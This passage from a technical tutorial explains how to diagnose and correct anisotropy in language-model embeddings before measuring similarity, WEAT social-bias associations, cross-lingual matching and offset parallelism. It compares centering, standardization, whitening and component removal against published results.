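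The method removes linguistic information along with the distortion. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the dominant directions of punctuation and common words such as "the" reflect sentence structure, so the full stops in "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." have similar vectors. The dominant directions of verbs reflect tense. In BERT, two occurrences of a verb with the same meaning but different tenses were on average 14.87 apart, while occurrences with the same tense but different meanings were 14.24 apart. The correction reversed the order, reducing these distances to 10.32 and 10.50. The order also reversed in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although the final gaps were small. This helps in a study of word meaning, but it removes information that a study of tense or syntax needs.

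Subtracting separate means also removes the differences between cluster means. Suppose two clusters have means (10, 0) and (−10, 0). The vectors (10, 1) and (−10, 1) have a cosine of −0.98 before the correction, but both become (0, 1) after step 2 and have a cosine of 1. An offset between vectors in different clusters changes by the difference between the cluster means, so the method is suitable only for offsets within a cluster.

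### Choosing the reference sample

A correction describes each vector relative to the reference sample, so the sample should contain the same kind of vectors as those being compared, taken from similar text. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct a test that measures social bias by comparing how close groups of words, such as names and pleasant adjectives, lie to each other. For each contextual model, they estimate the mean and covariance from up to 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, then apply the same ZCA whitening to all ten versions of the test. The sample is large and separate from the test words, so the test words can't determine their own correction.

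However, the whitening transform is fitted on sentences, while each test vector represents one word, averaged over up to 20 sentences. If word vectors have a different mean or covariance from sentence vectors, whitening leaves them with a nonzero mean or unequal variances. Ono and colleagues report mean cosines of 0.001 to 0.002 for the contextual models after whitening, but they measured these cosines on vectors sampled from the reference corpus. A better check would be to apply the fitted transform to a fresh set of word vectors and compute their mean cosine and participation ratio. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how much their results depend on the corpus.

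#### Tokens or word types

Static vectors raise a further question, because they provide one vector for each word type, however often the word occurs. "The" makes up about 5.9% of English text and is roughly 1.7 million times as frequent as "isotropy", yet both have the same influence on an ordinary mean. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, instead weight each word w by its frequency p(w):

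μ_p = Σ p(w) w

C_p = Σ p(w) (w − μ_p)(w − μ_p)ᵀ

The method then whitens as usual with μ_p and C_p. It is named after Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare.

The weighting can move the origin a long way. Suppose a vocabulary has 10 common words, which together make up half of all text, and 990 rare ones. One coordinate is 1 for the common words and −1 for the rare ones. Its unweighted mean is −0.98, and subtracting that moves the common words to 1.98 and the rare ones to −0.02. The weighted mean is 0, so subtracting it leaves the values at 1 and −1. Unweighted centering therefore makes the common words look much more like each other in this coordinate than the rare words do.

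Contextual embeddings from running text don't need these weights, because common words already appear many times in the sample. Yokoi and colleagues note that uniform weighting tends to work well for these embeddings. But the weights matter again if a researcher averages all occurrences of each word into a single vector before fitting. For static vectors, Yamagiwa and colleagues got a similar effect by drawing 100,000 words in proportion to their frequency. This gave them 14,942 different words, and they then added another 15,058 to cover more of the vocabulary.

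A sample of types is appropriate for claims about the vocabulary, and tokens or frequency weights are appropriate for claims about text. Yokoi and colleagues got better scores when they took the frequencies from the evaluation texts, which also suggests that the sample should match the data being compared.

#### First tokens

Extreme values at the first position can spoil the fit for all the other tokens. In the earlier example, a coordinate is 3,000 at the first of every 128 positions. If its values elsewhere instead have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16, like the other coordinates, including the first tokens raises its standard deviation to 264. Standardization then effectively deletes the coordinate by shrinking its standard deviation among ordinary tokens to 0.012, compared with 1 for the other coordinates.

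Leaving the first tokens out of the fit but keeping them in the comparison causes the opposite problem, because their standardized value is then 3,000/3.16, or about 950. Unless the first tokens are the subject of the study, it is best to exclude them from both.

#### One fit per layer

Each layer needs its own fit because a coordinate that dominates one layer may not dominate another, and a coordinate that dominates both can have a different mean in each. In XLM-R, coordinate 588 is the largest outlier in both layers for which Hämmerl and colleagues list outliers, but its mean is −15.18 in layer 8 and 17.86 in the last layer. The two means come from different texts, but the change of sign is probably real. Subtracting the layer 8 mean from the last layer's vectors would raise the coordinate's mean to about 33 instead of reducing it to zero.

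#### How many components to remove

Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about d/100 components, where d is the number of coordinates, which gives 3 for a 300-coordinate vector and 7 or 8 for a 768-coordinate one. Timkey and van Schijndel removed 7 and found that the results depended heavily on the number. In RoBERTa, agreement with human similarity ratings was better when they removed only one, and in the last layer of GPT-2 no number helped significantly.

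The spectrum is a better guide to how many components to remove than a fixed fraction of the dimensions. If one component has 95% of the variance and the others are about equal, there is no reason to remove seven. Rajaee and Pilehvar chose the number that gave the best score on a development set, which is reasonable for improving a system but less reasonable for studying a model. Researchers who tune the number on the result they are studying can end up selecting the result they expected. Reporting the outcome for several values, such as 0, 1, 3 and 7, makes this easier to detect.

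#### How strongly to regularize

Whitening divides by the square root of each variance, so a direction with almost no variance gets an enormous multiplier. *Isotropy Matters* proposes Soft-ZCA, which adds a constant ε to every variance first:

W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ

In the worked example, the cosine of a and b becomes −0.9/(1 + ε). It is −0.82 for ε = 0.1 and −0.45 for ε = 1, and it approaches 0 as ε grows. Soft-ZCA therefore covers the range from full whitening to centering alone.

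The effect of a given ε depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every vector quadruples the variances, so the same ε is a quarter as large relative to them. Ono and colleagues use ε = 0.001 for all seven models and report no test of other values. Setting ε as a fraction of the average variance would make models easier to compare.

Adding a constant can make whitening possible to compute without making it reliable. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) adds one only if the smallest variance is negative or below 10⁻¹⁶, and then just enough to fix this. This makes the matrix invertible, but a direction with a variance of 10⁻¹² is still stretched by a factor of a million.

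### Why whitening a small sample erases the data

The most serious fitting error is to whiten a small set of vectors with a covariance matrix estimated from those same vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent and there are no more of them than coordinates, whitening gives every pair the same cosine, whatever the original vectors were.

1. Center the n vectors and make them the columns of a matrix X. The columns now add up to zero, so every row of X is perpendicular to the vector **1** = (1, …, 1).
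2. Some directions have zero variance, so whitening has to use the pseudoinverse, written ⁺, which inverts a matrix only where it isn't zero. Apart from a constant factor, the matrix of dot products between the whitened vectors is K = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X = X⁺X. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) derives the same expression for fully whitened data.
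3. X⁺X is the projection onto the space that the rows of X span. Because the original vectors are linearly independent, this space has n − 1 dimensions and contains everything perpendicular to **1**. Only one matrix projects onto that space, so K = I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ.
4. Every diagonal entry of K is 1 − 1/n and every other entry is −1/n. The cosine of any pair is therefore −1/(n − 1).

At step 3, K depends only on n and not on the data. For 100 words in a layer with 768 coordinates, every pair, including synonyms, has a cosine of −0.0101, the same value that random numbers would give.

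Offsets fare no better. For four different whitened vectors,

(z₁ − z₂) · (z₃ − z₄) = K₁₃ − K₁₄ − K₂₃ + K₂₄ = 0

because the four entries are equal. The offset from "man" to "woman" would be exactly perpendicular to the offset from "king" to "queen" in every model. Two offsets that start at the same vector, or end at the same vector, would always have a cosine of 0.5. If one offset starts where the other ends, the cosine would always be −0.5. A researcher could easily mistake these values for evidence that a model stores different relations in independent directions.

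The problem shrinks gradually as n rises above d. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* counts the independent numbers needed to describe all the dot products of the uncentered vectors. For 1,000 vectors with 768 coordinates, the count is 473,472 before whitening and at most 178,176 after. For 100,000 vectors, whitening reduces the count by less than 1%.

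Centering has a milder version of the same problem. Centering two different vectors on their mean makes each the negative of the other, so their cosine is always −1. With n vectors of similar length, the average cosine is about −1/(n − 1), but individual pairs can still differ.

#### A larger sample or shrinkage

A separate reference sample avoids this circularity, because the vectors in the comparison no longer determine their own covariance matrix. The sample must still be much larger than d, because a finite sample makes some directions appear to have more variance than others even when the true variances are all equal. For N normally distributed vectors with a variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated variances range from roughly (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))².

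| Coordinates | Reference vectors | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,536 | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 768 | 7,680 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 768 | 100,000 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.64 | 1.45 |

In the first row, whitening would stretch some directions by a factor of 3.4 and shrink others to 0.59 of their length, even though the layer's true variance is the same in every direction. Standardization needs less data because it estimates only d variances, instead of d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances. With 1,000 normally distributed vectors, the standard error of each standard deviation is about 2% of its value.

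If a larger sample isn't available, shrinkage can help. Linear shrinkage replaces C with (1 − α)C + αvI, where v is the average variance and α is between 0 and 1. Whitening with this matrix gives the same cosines as Soft-ZCA with ε = αv/(1 − α). Shrinkage prevents the exact collapse described above because the strong and weak directions no longer end up with equal variance, but a very small ε gives nearly the same result.

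Nonlinear shrinkage adjusts each estimated variance by a different amount. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) compares it with ordinary whitening for classifiers trained on a model's vectors. On synthetic data with as many examples as dimensions, ordinary whitening did poorly because it greatly magnified features that contained only noise. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with far more examples than dimensions, the two methods performed almost equally well. Shrinkage is therefore most useful when the sample is small relative to the number of dimensions, and it does little harm otherwise.

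### From diagnosis to correction

The safest choice is the mildest correction that fixes the diagnosed problem, because every stronger correction removes more of what the model learned. The following table starts with the mildest.

| Diagnosis | Correction |
|---|---|
| The measurement uses only offsets or Euclidean distances, and no direction dominates the variance | None, because the shared mean cancels |
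| The distortion disappears without the first position and special tokens | Leave those tokens out |
| The mean cosine is high, but the centered vectors have a large participation ratio | Centering |
| A few coordinates still determine the centered cosines | Standardization, or deletion if those coordinates are irrelevant to the question |
| One direction dominates, but no single coordinate does | Remove as few top components as possible |
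| Clusters have different dominant directions, and all comparisons are within clusters | Cluster-wise component removal |
| The question requires equal variance in every direction, and the reference sample is many times larger than d | Whitening with shrinkage |
| There is no reference sample | Ranking, if the shared mean is small or lies along a few coordinates |

Deleting one extreme coordinate can be a milder correction than standardizing all of them. If the other coordinates have very different but reasonable variances, deletion preserves their relative scales, while standardization rescales every coordinate. Standardization is safer if the extreme coordinate might carry relevant information.

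After each correction, the researcher should repeat the diagnosis on vectors outside the reference sample and stop once a few directions no longer determine the result. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting corrected results next to uncorrected ones. This is especially important for whitening, which can change the result by removing a distortion or by magnifying noise.

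## Redoing similarity and association tests after correction

Every correction changes the cosines, so a change alone does not show that the new values are better. Researchers can check similarity scores against human ratings and known translations. Correction usually improves agreement with these when a few directions dominate the original vectors. Tests for social bias have no such outside check, so although a correction can reverse their results, the reversal does not show which result is right.

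### Word similarity in late layers

Timkey and van Schijndel cite a 2020 study by Bommasani and colleagues in which cosines from the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet had little or no correlation with human judgments of similarity. Researchers used to think that the last layers of language models lost information about word meaning, and they usually explained this by saying that late layers specialize in the training task, such as predicting a missing word.

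In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether rogue dimensions were responsible. They used four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related two words are: RG65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. Because people had rated the words without context, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. For each layer, they computed the Spearman correlation between the ratings of 4,577 word pairs and the cosines between the pairs' averaged vectors.

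| Treatment | Effect on agreement with human ratings | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drops in late layers | |
| Centering | Large gains in most models | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardization | The most consistent gains | Early layers of BERT |
| Removing seven top components | Generally large gains | Last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Ranking | Gains in every layer of every model | Often weaker than standardization or component removal |

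After standardization, the late layers agreed with the ratings as well as the middle layers did, and sometimes better. The late layers had encoded word meaning all along, but a few coordinates dominated the cosine and obscured it. As expected, centering fails where the dominant coordinates have very high variance.

This evidence is fairly strong because standardization has no settings that a researcher could tune to fit the ratings. But it covers only averaged word vectors. Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels much of what depends on context, so the test doesn't show how well late layers separate the senses of a word. These layers may keep word meaning and still specialize in prediction.

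Ono and colleagues later ran similar tests with whitening. The table shows the Spearman correlations before and after, computed from the final layer of each contextual model. STS-B contains sentence pairs, and the other two datasets contain word pairs. The two SimCSE models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra contrastive training, which pushes the vectors of different sentences apart.

| Model | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
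|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| GloVe | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.297 → 0.380 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.436 → 0.407 | 0.845 → 0.811 |

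After whitening, GPT-2 improves by a large margin on all three benchmarks. BERT gets better at comparing words but worse at comparing sentences. Ono and colleagues fitted the whitening on sentences, which should have favored the sentence benchmark, STS-B, so a mismatch between words and sentences can't explain BERT's mixed result.

### How much a word changes with context

The same problem affects claims about how much a word's vector depends on context. Ethayarajh measured a word's *self-similarity*, the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences, and subtracted the average cosine between vectors of random words in the same layer. This adjusted score fell in the higher layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. It was close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer, so Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors there were almost as context-specific as they could be.

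However, the subtraction makes a low score unavoidable when the vectors lie in a narrow cone. No cosine can exceed 1, so if random words have an average cosine of b, the adjusted score can't exceed 1 − b. In a layer with a baseline of 0.99, every word scores at most 0.01, even if context has no effect on its vector.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each vector is a shared mean plus a remainder, and the remainders all have the same length and are perpendicular to the mean. If two vectors have cosine c after centering, their original cosine is

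b + (1 − b)c

Subtracting b leaves (1 − b)c, where c is the average centered cosine between a word's occurrences. If c is 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.2 in a layer with b = 0.6, but only 0.005 in a layer with b = 0.99. Dividing the adjusted score by 1 − b, as Park and colleagues do, gives 0.5 in both layers.

Division can't correct for a rogue dimension that changes the order of the cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel's deletion test, described earlier, showed that a few such coordinates caused the apparent loss of word identity in GPT-2's late layers, but those layers may still be more context-specific than early ones.

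#### Words in the same sentence

Ethayarajh also measured *intra-sentence similarity*, the average cosine similarity between each word vector in a sentence and the mean of those vectors. After he subtracted the random-word baseline, this score rose with depth in ELMo, generally fell in BERT and was close to 0 in most layers of GPT-2. He concluded that the three models use context in very different ways.

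The baseline is too low for this measure, because it compares two separate words, while the measure compares a word with an average that includes that word. For n unrelated vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine b, the cosine between each vector and their average is

√(b + (1 − b)/n)

With ten words and b = 0.4, this is 0.68, so a sentence of unrelated words would have an adjusted score of 0.28. Ethayarajh's scores for ELMo and BERT were above 0.20 in all but one layer, which is not enough to show that words in the same sentence are related. A better baseline would average as many words as the real sentence has, drawn at random from different sentences.

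GPT-2 has the opposite problem. With b = 0.6, ten unrelated words would score about 0.20, but the reported score is near 0. The most likely reason is GPT-2's very long first-token vector, which points in a different direction from the others and dominates the sentence average. This explanation fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that, after they deleted five coordinates, intra-sentence similarity differed much less across the models and rose steadily with depth.

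#### Whether one vector could replace them all

Ethayarajh's best-known claim is that, on average, a single static vector can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings. His formula for this variance uses uncentered vectors, as does his measure for random words.

The reported values can't come from this formula. In ELMo's input layer, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so one vector explains 100% of the sum of squares. Yet Ethayarajh reports an average below 5% for all layers of ELMo, even before subtracting a baseline. The calculation probably centered each word's vectors first, which removes the part that a static vector could represent. If so, the result shows that a word's vectors vary around their mean in many directions, but the mean could still be a good replacement for them.

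### Association tests for social bias

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the word embedding association test (WEAT) in 2017 to measure whether one group of words is closer than another to a set of attributes. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from their reaction times.

The test uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X could contain musical instruments, Y weapons, A pleasant words and B unpleasant words.

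1. For each target word w, compute s(w), its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B.
2. Compute the effect size:

   d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

3. Randomly divide the target words into two new sets of equal size, many times. The p-value is the proportion of these divisions that give a larger difference between the sets than the real one.

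A positive d means instruments are closer to pleasant words than weapons are. Its largest possible value is 2, which occurs when every word in X has one score and every word in Y has another, lower score.

#### How a correction can reverse the result

Suppose every instrument has the vector (−3, 1), every weapon (3, −1), every pleasant word (3, 1) and every unpleasant word (−3, −1). The reference sample has a mean of zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1.

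| Treatment | s for instruments | s for weapons | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.6 | 1.6 | −2 |
| Standardization | 0 | 0 | Undefined, no association |
| Deleting the large coordinate | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The same vectors can therefore show a reversed association, no association or the expected one. If the large coordinate only reflects word frequency, deleting it gives the best answer. If it reflects how pleasant these words' contexts are, the original result may be the right one. We can't tell from the effect sizes which is true.

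#### Ten tests on seven models

Ono and colleagues applied ten standard versions of WEAT to the seven models in the benchmark table above, before and after whitening. Of the 70 effects, 44 were significant before whitening and 42 after, but 12 lost significance and 10 gained it.

| Tests | Combinations of test and model | Lost significance | Gained significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or instruments against insects or weapons | 14 | 1 | 4 |
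| European-American against African-American names | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Gender, with careers, science and mathematics | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| Illness and age | 14 | 1 | 3 |

Ono and colleagues count 29 effects that changed significance or shifted by more than 0.5. They leave out six large shifts in effects that were not significant before or after whitening. Including those brings the count to 35 of the 70 effects.

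GPT-2 changed the most. Its d went from −0.87 to 1.05 on instruments and weapons, and from −0.01 to 1.55 on mental and physical illness. It also changed sign on the two tests that compare the arts with mathematics and science, from −0.58 to 0.69 and from −0.54 to 0.81, although none of these four values was significant.

The significance test counts only effects in the expected direction, which obscures how extreme the first reversal was. The original p-value for instruments and weapons was 0.9993, meaning that nearly every random division gave a higher score than the real one. The original GPT-2 vectors therefore placed weapons significantly closer to pleasant words. Ono and colleagues record this as a non-significant effect that became significant, but a two-sided test would show two significant effects in opposite directions.

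In other cases, a change in significance reflects only a small change in the effect. For SimCSE-BERT, one of the race tests lost significance when d fell from 0.50 to 0.32 and the p-value rose from 0.022 to 0.100. The eight losses in the race tests are also not independent, because two of the three tests give almost the same effect sizes in most models. Those two tests account for four of the losses, two in GPT-2 and two in BERT. The size of the changes in d is better evidence of distortion than the number of p-values that crossed 0.05.

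#### Why the mean cosine does not predict the changes

A narrow cone by itself would not change d. In the simple model above, every cosine is b + (1 − b)c. The b cancels in s, which is a difference between two average cosines, and the (1 − b) cancels when s is divided by the standard deviation to get d. GPT-2's mean cosine of 0.997 would therefore not affect d if all its remainders had the same length and were perpendicular to the mean.

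The mean cosine is a poor guide to how much whitening changes the results. Only one of RoBERTa's ten effects changed significance, although its mean cosine is 0.954, while three changed for word2vec, whose mean cosine is 0.059. The changes must have other causes, such as dominant directions, remainders of different lengths, or weak directions that whitening magnifies. Testing centering and standardization as well would help separate these causes, but Ono and colleagues report only the original and whitened results.

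#### Whether the whitened scores are more accurate

The best argument for the whitened scores is that GPT-2 does better on the similarity benchmarks with them. When cosines correlate with human ratings at only 0.263, a bias test based on them deserves little trust. But better average agreement with human ratings on ordinary word pairs does not show that the new distances between names and pleasant words are correct.

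Whitening didn't improve SimCSE-RoBERTa's score on any of the three benchmarks, but it reduced the effect size d on the instruments and weapons test from 1.47 to 0.15 and reversed the sign of the illness result, from 1.12 to −0.78. Even if the benchmarks justify trusting GPT-2's association scores after whitening, they give no reason to trust SimCSE-RoBERTa's.

Ono and colleagues also point out that people reliably associate flowers and instruments with pleasant words, and conclude that distortion probably caused these associations to be missing from the original contextual models. This is reasonable, but all ten tests, including the race tests, correspond to associations found in people. If agreement with people supports whitening when an effect appears, it should count against whitening when an effect disappears. Ono and colleagues instead interpret the effects lost in the race tests as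 inflated bias that whitening removed.

Another concern is that the correction is fitted on sentences but applied to averaged word vectors. A leftover shared mean would have little effect on d, for the same reason that a cone does, but a difference in covariance could change it. The gains on WordSim-353 suggest that the fit is good enough to be useful for most contextual models, but it could still suit names poorly.

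No correct value of d is known for any of these models, so the results show that the original scores are unstable but do not show that the whitened ones are right. Ono and colleagues say that earlier findings are not necessarily invalid. A stronger test would be to train a model on text with associations of known strength, then check which correction recovers them. Comparing the scores with biased behavior in the model's output would also help, although Ono and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether WEAT scores predict such behavior.

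### Matching sentences across languages

Translation is easier to judge than bias because each sentence has a known match. Hämmerl and colleagues used Tatoeba, a collection of sentences in 36 languages with English translations. For each sentence, they picked the translation with the highest cosine from at most 1,000 candidates. They also compared cosines with human similarity ratings on four sets of 250 cross-lingual sentence pairs.

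The models were XLM-R, mBERT and a multilingual version of Sentence-BERT (S-BERT), which was made by training XLM-R further on translated sentences. The last column gives the average Pearson correlation over the four rating sets.

| Model and correction | Translations found | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 50.35% | 0.06 |
| XLM-R, coordinate 588 deleted | 52.99% | Not reported |
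| XLM-R, 18 large coordinates deleted | 60.09% | Not reported |
| XLM-R, cluster-wise removal | 69.01% | 0.31 |
| XLM-R, whitening | 70.03% | 0.33 |
| mBERT | 37.53% | 0.19 |
| mBERT, cluster-wise removal | 45.79% | 0.26 |
| mBERT, whitening | 45.14% | 0.23 |
| S-BERT | 85.17% | 0.64 |
| S-BERT, cluster-wise removal | 86.36% | 0.61 |
| S-BERT, whitening | 87.35% | 0.62 |

Coordinate 588 accounts for most of XLM-R's mean cosine similarity, but deleting it increases the share of translations found by only 2.6 percentage points. The coordinate must therefore mostly raise the scores of correct and incorrect candidates alike.

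The larger gains from whitening and cluster-wise removal may come more from removing differences between languages than from reducing anisotropy in general. In plots of XLM-R's original vectors, Arabic and Bengali sentences were each almost completely separate from English ones. Cluster-wise removal raised accuracy by more than 20 points for Arabic and Bengali but by only about 5 for German. If the clustering step puts each language in its own cluster, subtracting the cluster means also removes the average difference between the languages. This helps to find translations but would hide the difference from a researcher who wanted to study it.

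The correlations with human ratings call for some caution because Hämmerl and colleagues fitted each correction on the test sentences, and a rating set contains at most 500 sentences for 768 coordinates. Exact whitening of all the sentences together could have given every pair the same cosine, as shown earlier. The reported correlations aren't zero, so the procedure must have differed, perhaps by whitening each language separately. The correlations would be easier to interpret if the corrections had been fitted on a large separate sample.

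Baselines also differ between languages. In mBERT's last layer, random sentences have a mean cosine of 0.49 in English and 0.69 in Swahili. In S-BERT, the values are 0.17 and 0.59. A cosine of 0.6 would be above the English baseline in both models but roughly equal to or below the Swahili one, so each language needs its own baseline.

### Cosine compared with ranks

A researcher can also leave the vectors unchanged and use a different similarity measure. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* compared 19 measures on 19 text encoders. It scored each measure by its Spearman correlation with the ratings or labels of sentence pairs in seven datasets.

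The study split the encoders by the share of variance in their largest coordinate. This share was above 0.01 in nine encoders and below 0.01 in ten.

| Measure | Average gain over cosine, dominant coordinate | Average gain over cosine, no dominant coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of coordinates | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Sum of absolute differences | +0.028 | −0.001 |
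| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

Canberra distance divides the absolute difference in each coordinate by the sum of that coordinate's absolute values in the two vectors. This limits how much one large coordinate can contribute, as ranking also does but Euclidean distance does not. The dot product does badly because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

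Across the encoders, the share of variance in the largest coordinate had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the best gain over cosine, or 0.91 without GPT-2, which is an extreme case. The mean cosine of random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. E5-large shows why, since its random pairs have a mean cosine of 0.70, but its variance is spread over many directions and cosine works as well as the alternatives.

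The study then removed the top ten principal components and repeated the measurements. For the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate, the cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions instead shrank it by only about 10%, so the dominant directions probably caused the problem, although removing them also removes any other information they carry.

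These figures also show that correcting the vectors can work better than switching to ranks. Ranking raised the average from 0.324 to about 0.377, more than removing one component did (0.364) but less than removing ten did. Timkey and van Schijndel likewise found that ranking often did worse than standardization.

For GPT-2, leaving out the first token may be a simpler and milder correction than changing the measure or removing ten components. Ranking and similar measures improved GPT-2's correlation by up to 0.148, far more than for any other encoder. But the study averaged GPT-2's token vectors, and if those averages include the first token, that token alone could cause much of the distortion.

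#### When only the scale is wrong

Some applications need scores with a consistent meaning, such as those that count two texts as duplicates above a set threshold. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) describes how the cosine between unrelated texts can be large and positive, depending on the encoder. In the comparison of 19 encoders, random pairs averaged 0.70 in E5-large, 0.31 in BGE-large and 0.02 in all-MiniLM-L6, so a score of 0.8 means different things in these models.

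If the cosines already rank the pairs correctly, a monotone calibration is enough. It maps each cosine to a new score without changing which pairs rank higher. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* fitted such a mapping on separate data, and the spread in mean squared error between the 19 measures fell from 0.052 to 0.0025. But calibration can't correct the order of the pairs if a rogue dimension has distorted it.

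### When correction lowers accuracy

Models trained to produce good cosines tend to lose accuracy after a strong correction. Whitening reduced the STS-B correlation of SimCSE-BERT from 0.840 to 0.786. The ten encoders without a dominant coordinate lost an average of 0.014 when the 2026 study removed their top ten components. Training has already made their dominant directions useful, so weakening those directions removes information.

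Whether whitening helps depends on the task as well as the model. Whitening multilingual S-BERT helped it find translations but slightly reduced its agreement with human ratings on all four rating sets. Finding a translation only requires the right sentence to score highest, so whitening can help with that even if it distorts the differences in score between partly similar sentences, which matter for predicting ratings.

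Evidence about classification is more limited. Hämmerl and colleagues cite experiments by Ding and colleagues, who fine-tuned several BERT-like models with a penalty for anisotropy and found no consistent improvement on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. This shows that greater isotropy doesn't reliably help, but not that whitening hurts, because a fine-tuning penalty differs from whitening finished vectors.

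The effect of whitening should depend on the classifier. If a linear classifier can separate two classes, it can still separate them after an invertible whitening transform, because the transform turns any flat boundary into another flat boundary, which the classifier can learn with different weights. Accuracy can still change if training penalizes large weights or if a small sample makes the whitening unreliable.

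Classifiers that use distances are more vulnerable. In the earlier ten-dimensional example, two clusters are centered at +10 and −10 on one coordinate. Before the variances are equalized, a random vector is almost always closer to another random vector from its own cluster than to one from the opposite cluster. Afterwards, this is true only about 66% of the time. Whitening is therefore risky before clustering or nearest-neighbor classification when differences between groups account for much of the variance.

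## Measuring offsets and parallelism without being misled

Similarity scores compare two vectors, but testing a relation such as "capital of" requires comparing offsets, such as those from "France" to "Paris" and from "China" to "Beijing". The *parallelism score* is the mean cosine between offsets for the same attribute in different contexts. A narrow cone can't distort this score, but a rogue dimension can raise or lower it. Even an accurate score can be high for pairs of words that have no particular relation to each other.

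### What cancels in an offset

Centering subtracts the same vector from every representation, and that vector cancels when we take the offset between two of them. Offsets and the cosines between them therefore stay the same, even if the mean is poorly estimated. If a parallelism score changes after centering, some other step must have caused the change.

One possible cause is centering the two ends of the pairs separately, for example by subtracting the mean country vector from each country and the mean capital vector from each capital. This subtracts the average offset from every offset, which removes the common direction that the score is meant to measure. If the N centered offsets have similar lengths, the score is close to −1/(N − 1), or −0.11 for ten pairs.

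Dividing each vector by its own length before subtracting also changes the offsets. The offset from (10, 0) to (13, 1) is (3, 1). Dividing first turns the two vectors into (1, 0) and (0.997, 0.077), and the offset becomes (−0.003, 0.077). When the vectors lie in a narrow cone, this division nearly erases the part of an offset that lies along the mean. Centering changes the resulting offsets only if it comes before the division.

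### What a high-variance coordinate does

Standardizing two vectors and then subtracting them gives the same result as dividing each coordinate of their offset by that coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose three coordinates have standard deviations of 50, 1 and 1. For each of two pairs of offsets, the table shows how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine.

| Offsets | Version | Cosine | First coordinate | Second | Third |
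|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 2, 1) and (−30, 2, −1) | Raw | −0.99 | −0.994 | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| | Standardized | 0.49 | −0.07 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| (30, 2, 0) and (30, −2, 0) | Raw | 0.99 | 0.996 | −0.004 | 0 |
| | Standardized | −0.83 | 0.08 | −0.92 | 0 |

In the first pair, both offsets rise by 2 in the second coordinate, which is two standard deviations. The raw cosine hides this agreement because the first coordinate moves in opposite directions. In the second pair, the first coordinate moves the same way by chance, so the raw cosine is near 1 even though the offsets disagree in the second coordinate.

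The standardized score is usually the better guide, because a change of 30 in the first coordinate is only 0.6 standard deviations and could easily occur between unrelated words. But if the first coordinate encodes the attribute under study, the raw score is more relevant.

Any invertible linear map preserves exact parallelism. If one offset is k times another, it remains so after standardization or whitening, so a cosine of exactly 1 stays at 1. But a cosine of 0.99 may not stay close to 1 after these transformations when the dimensions' standard deviations differ by a factor of 50.

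A dominant coordinate also makes high scores more likely by chance. The difference between two independent vectors from a layer has twice the covariance of one vector, so offsets keep all the layer's dominant directions. In the earlier example of a 768-coordinate layer where one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, random offsets have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.72, the same as random vectors. Four offsets form six pairs, so the parallelism score of four unrelated offsets has a standard deviation of 0.72/√6, or 0.29. If all 768 variances were equal, the standard deviation would be 0.015. A score of 0.3 is therefore only about one standard deviation above zero in the example layer, but it would be about 20 in a layer with equal variances, where it would be very strong evidence that the offsets are related.

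### Why analogies are a poor test of offsets

The analogy method, which Mikolov and colleagues proposed in 2013, tests offsets indirectly. Given "man", "woman" and "king" as a, a\* and b, it computes the point a\* − a + b and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. If the answer is "queen", researchers count it as evidence for a consistent offset.

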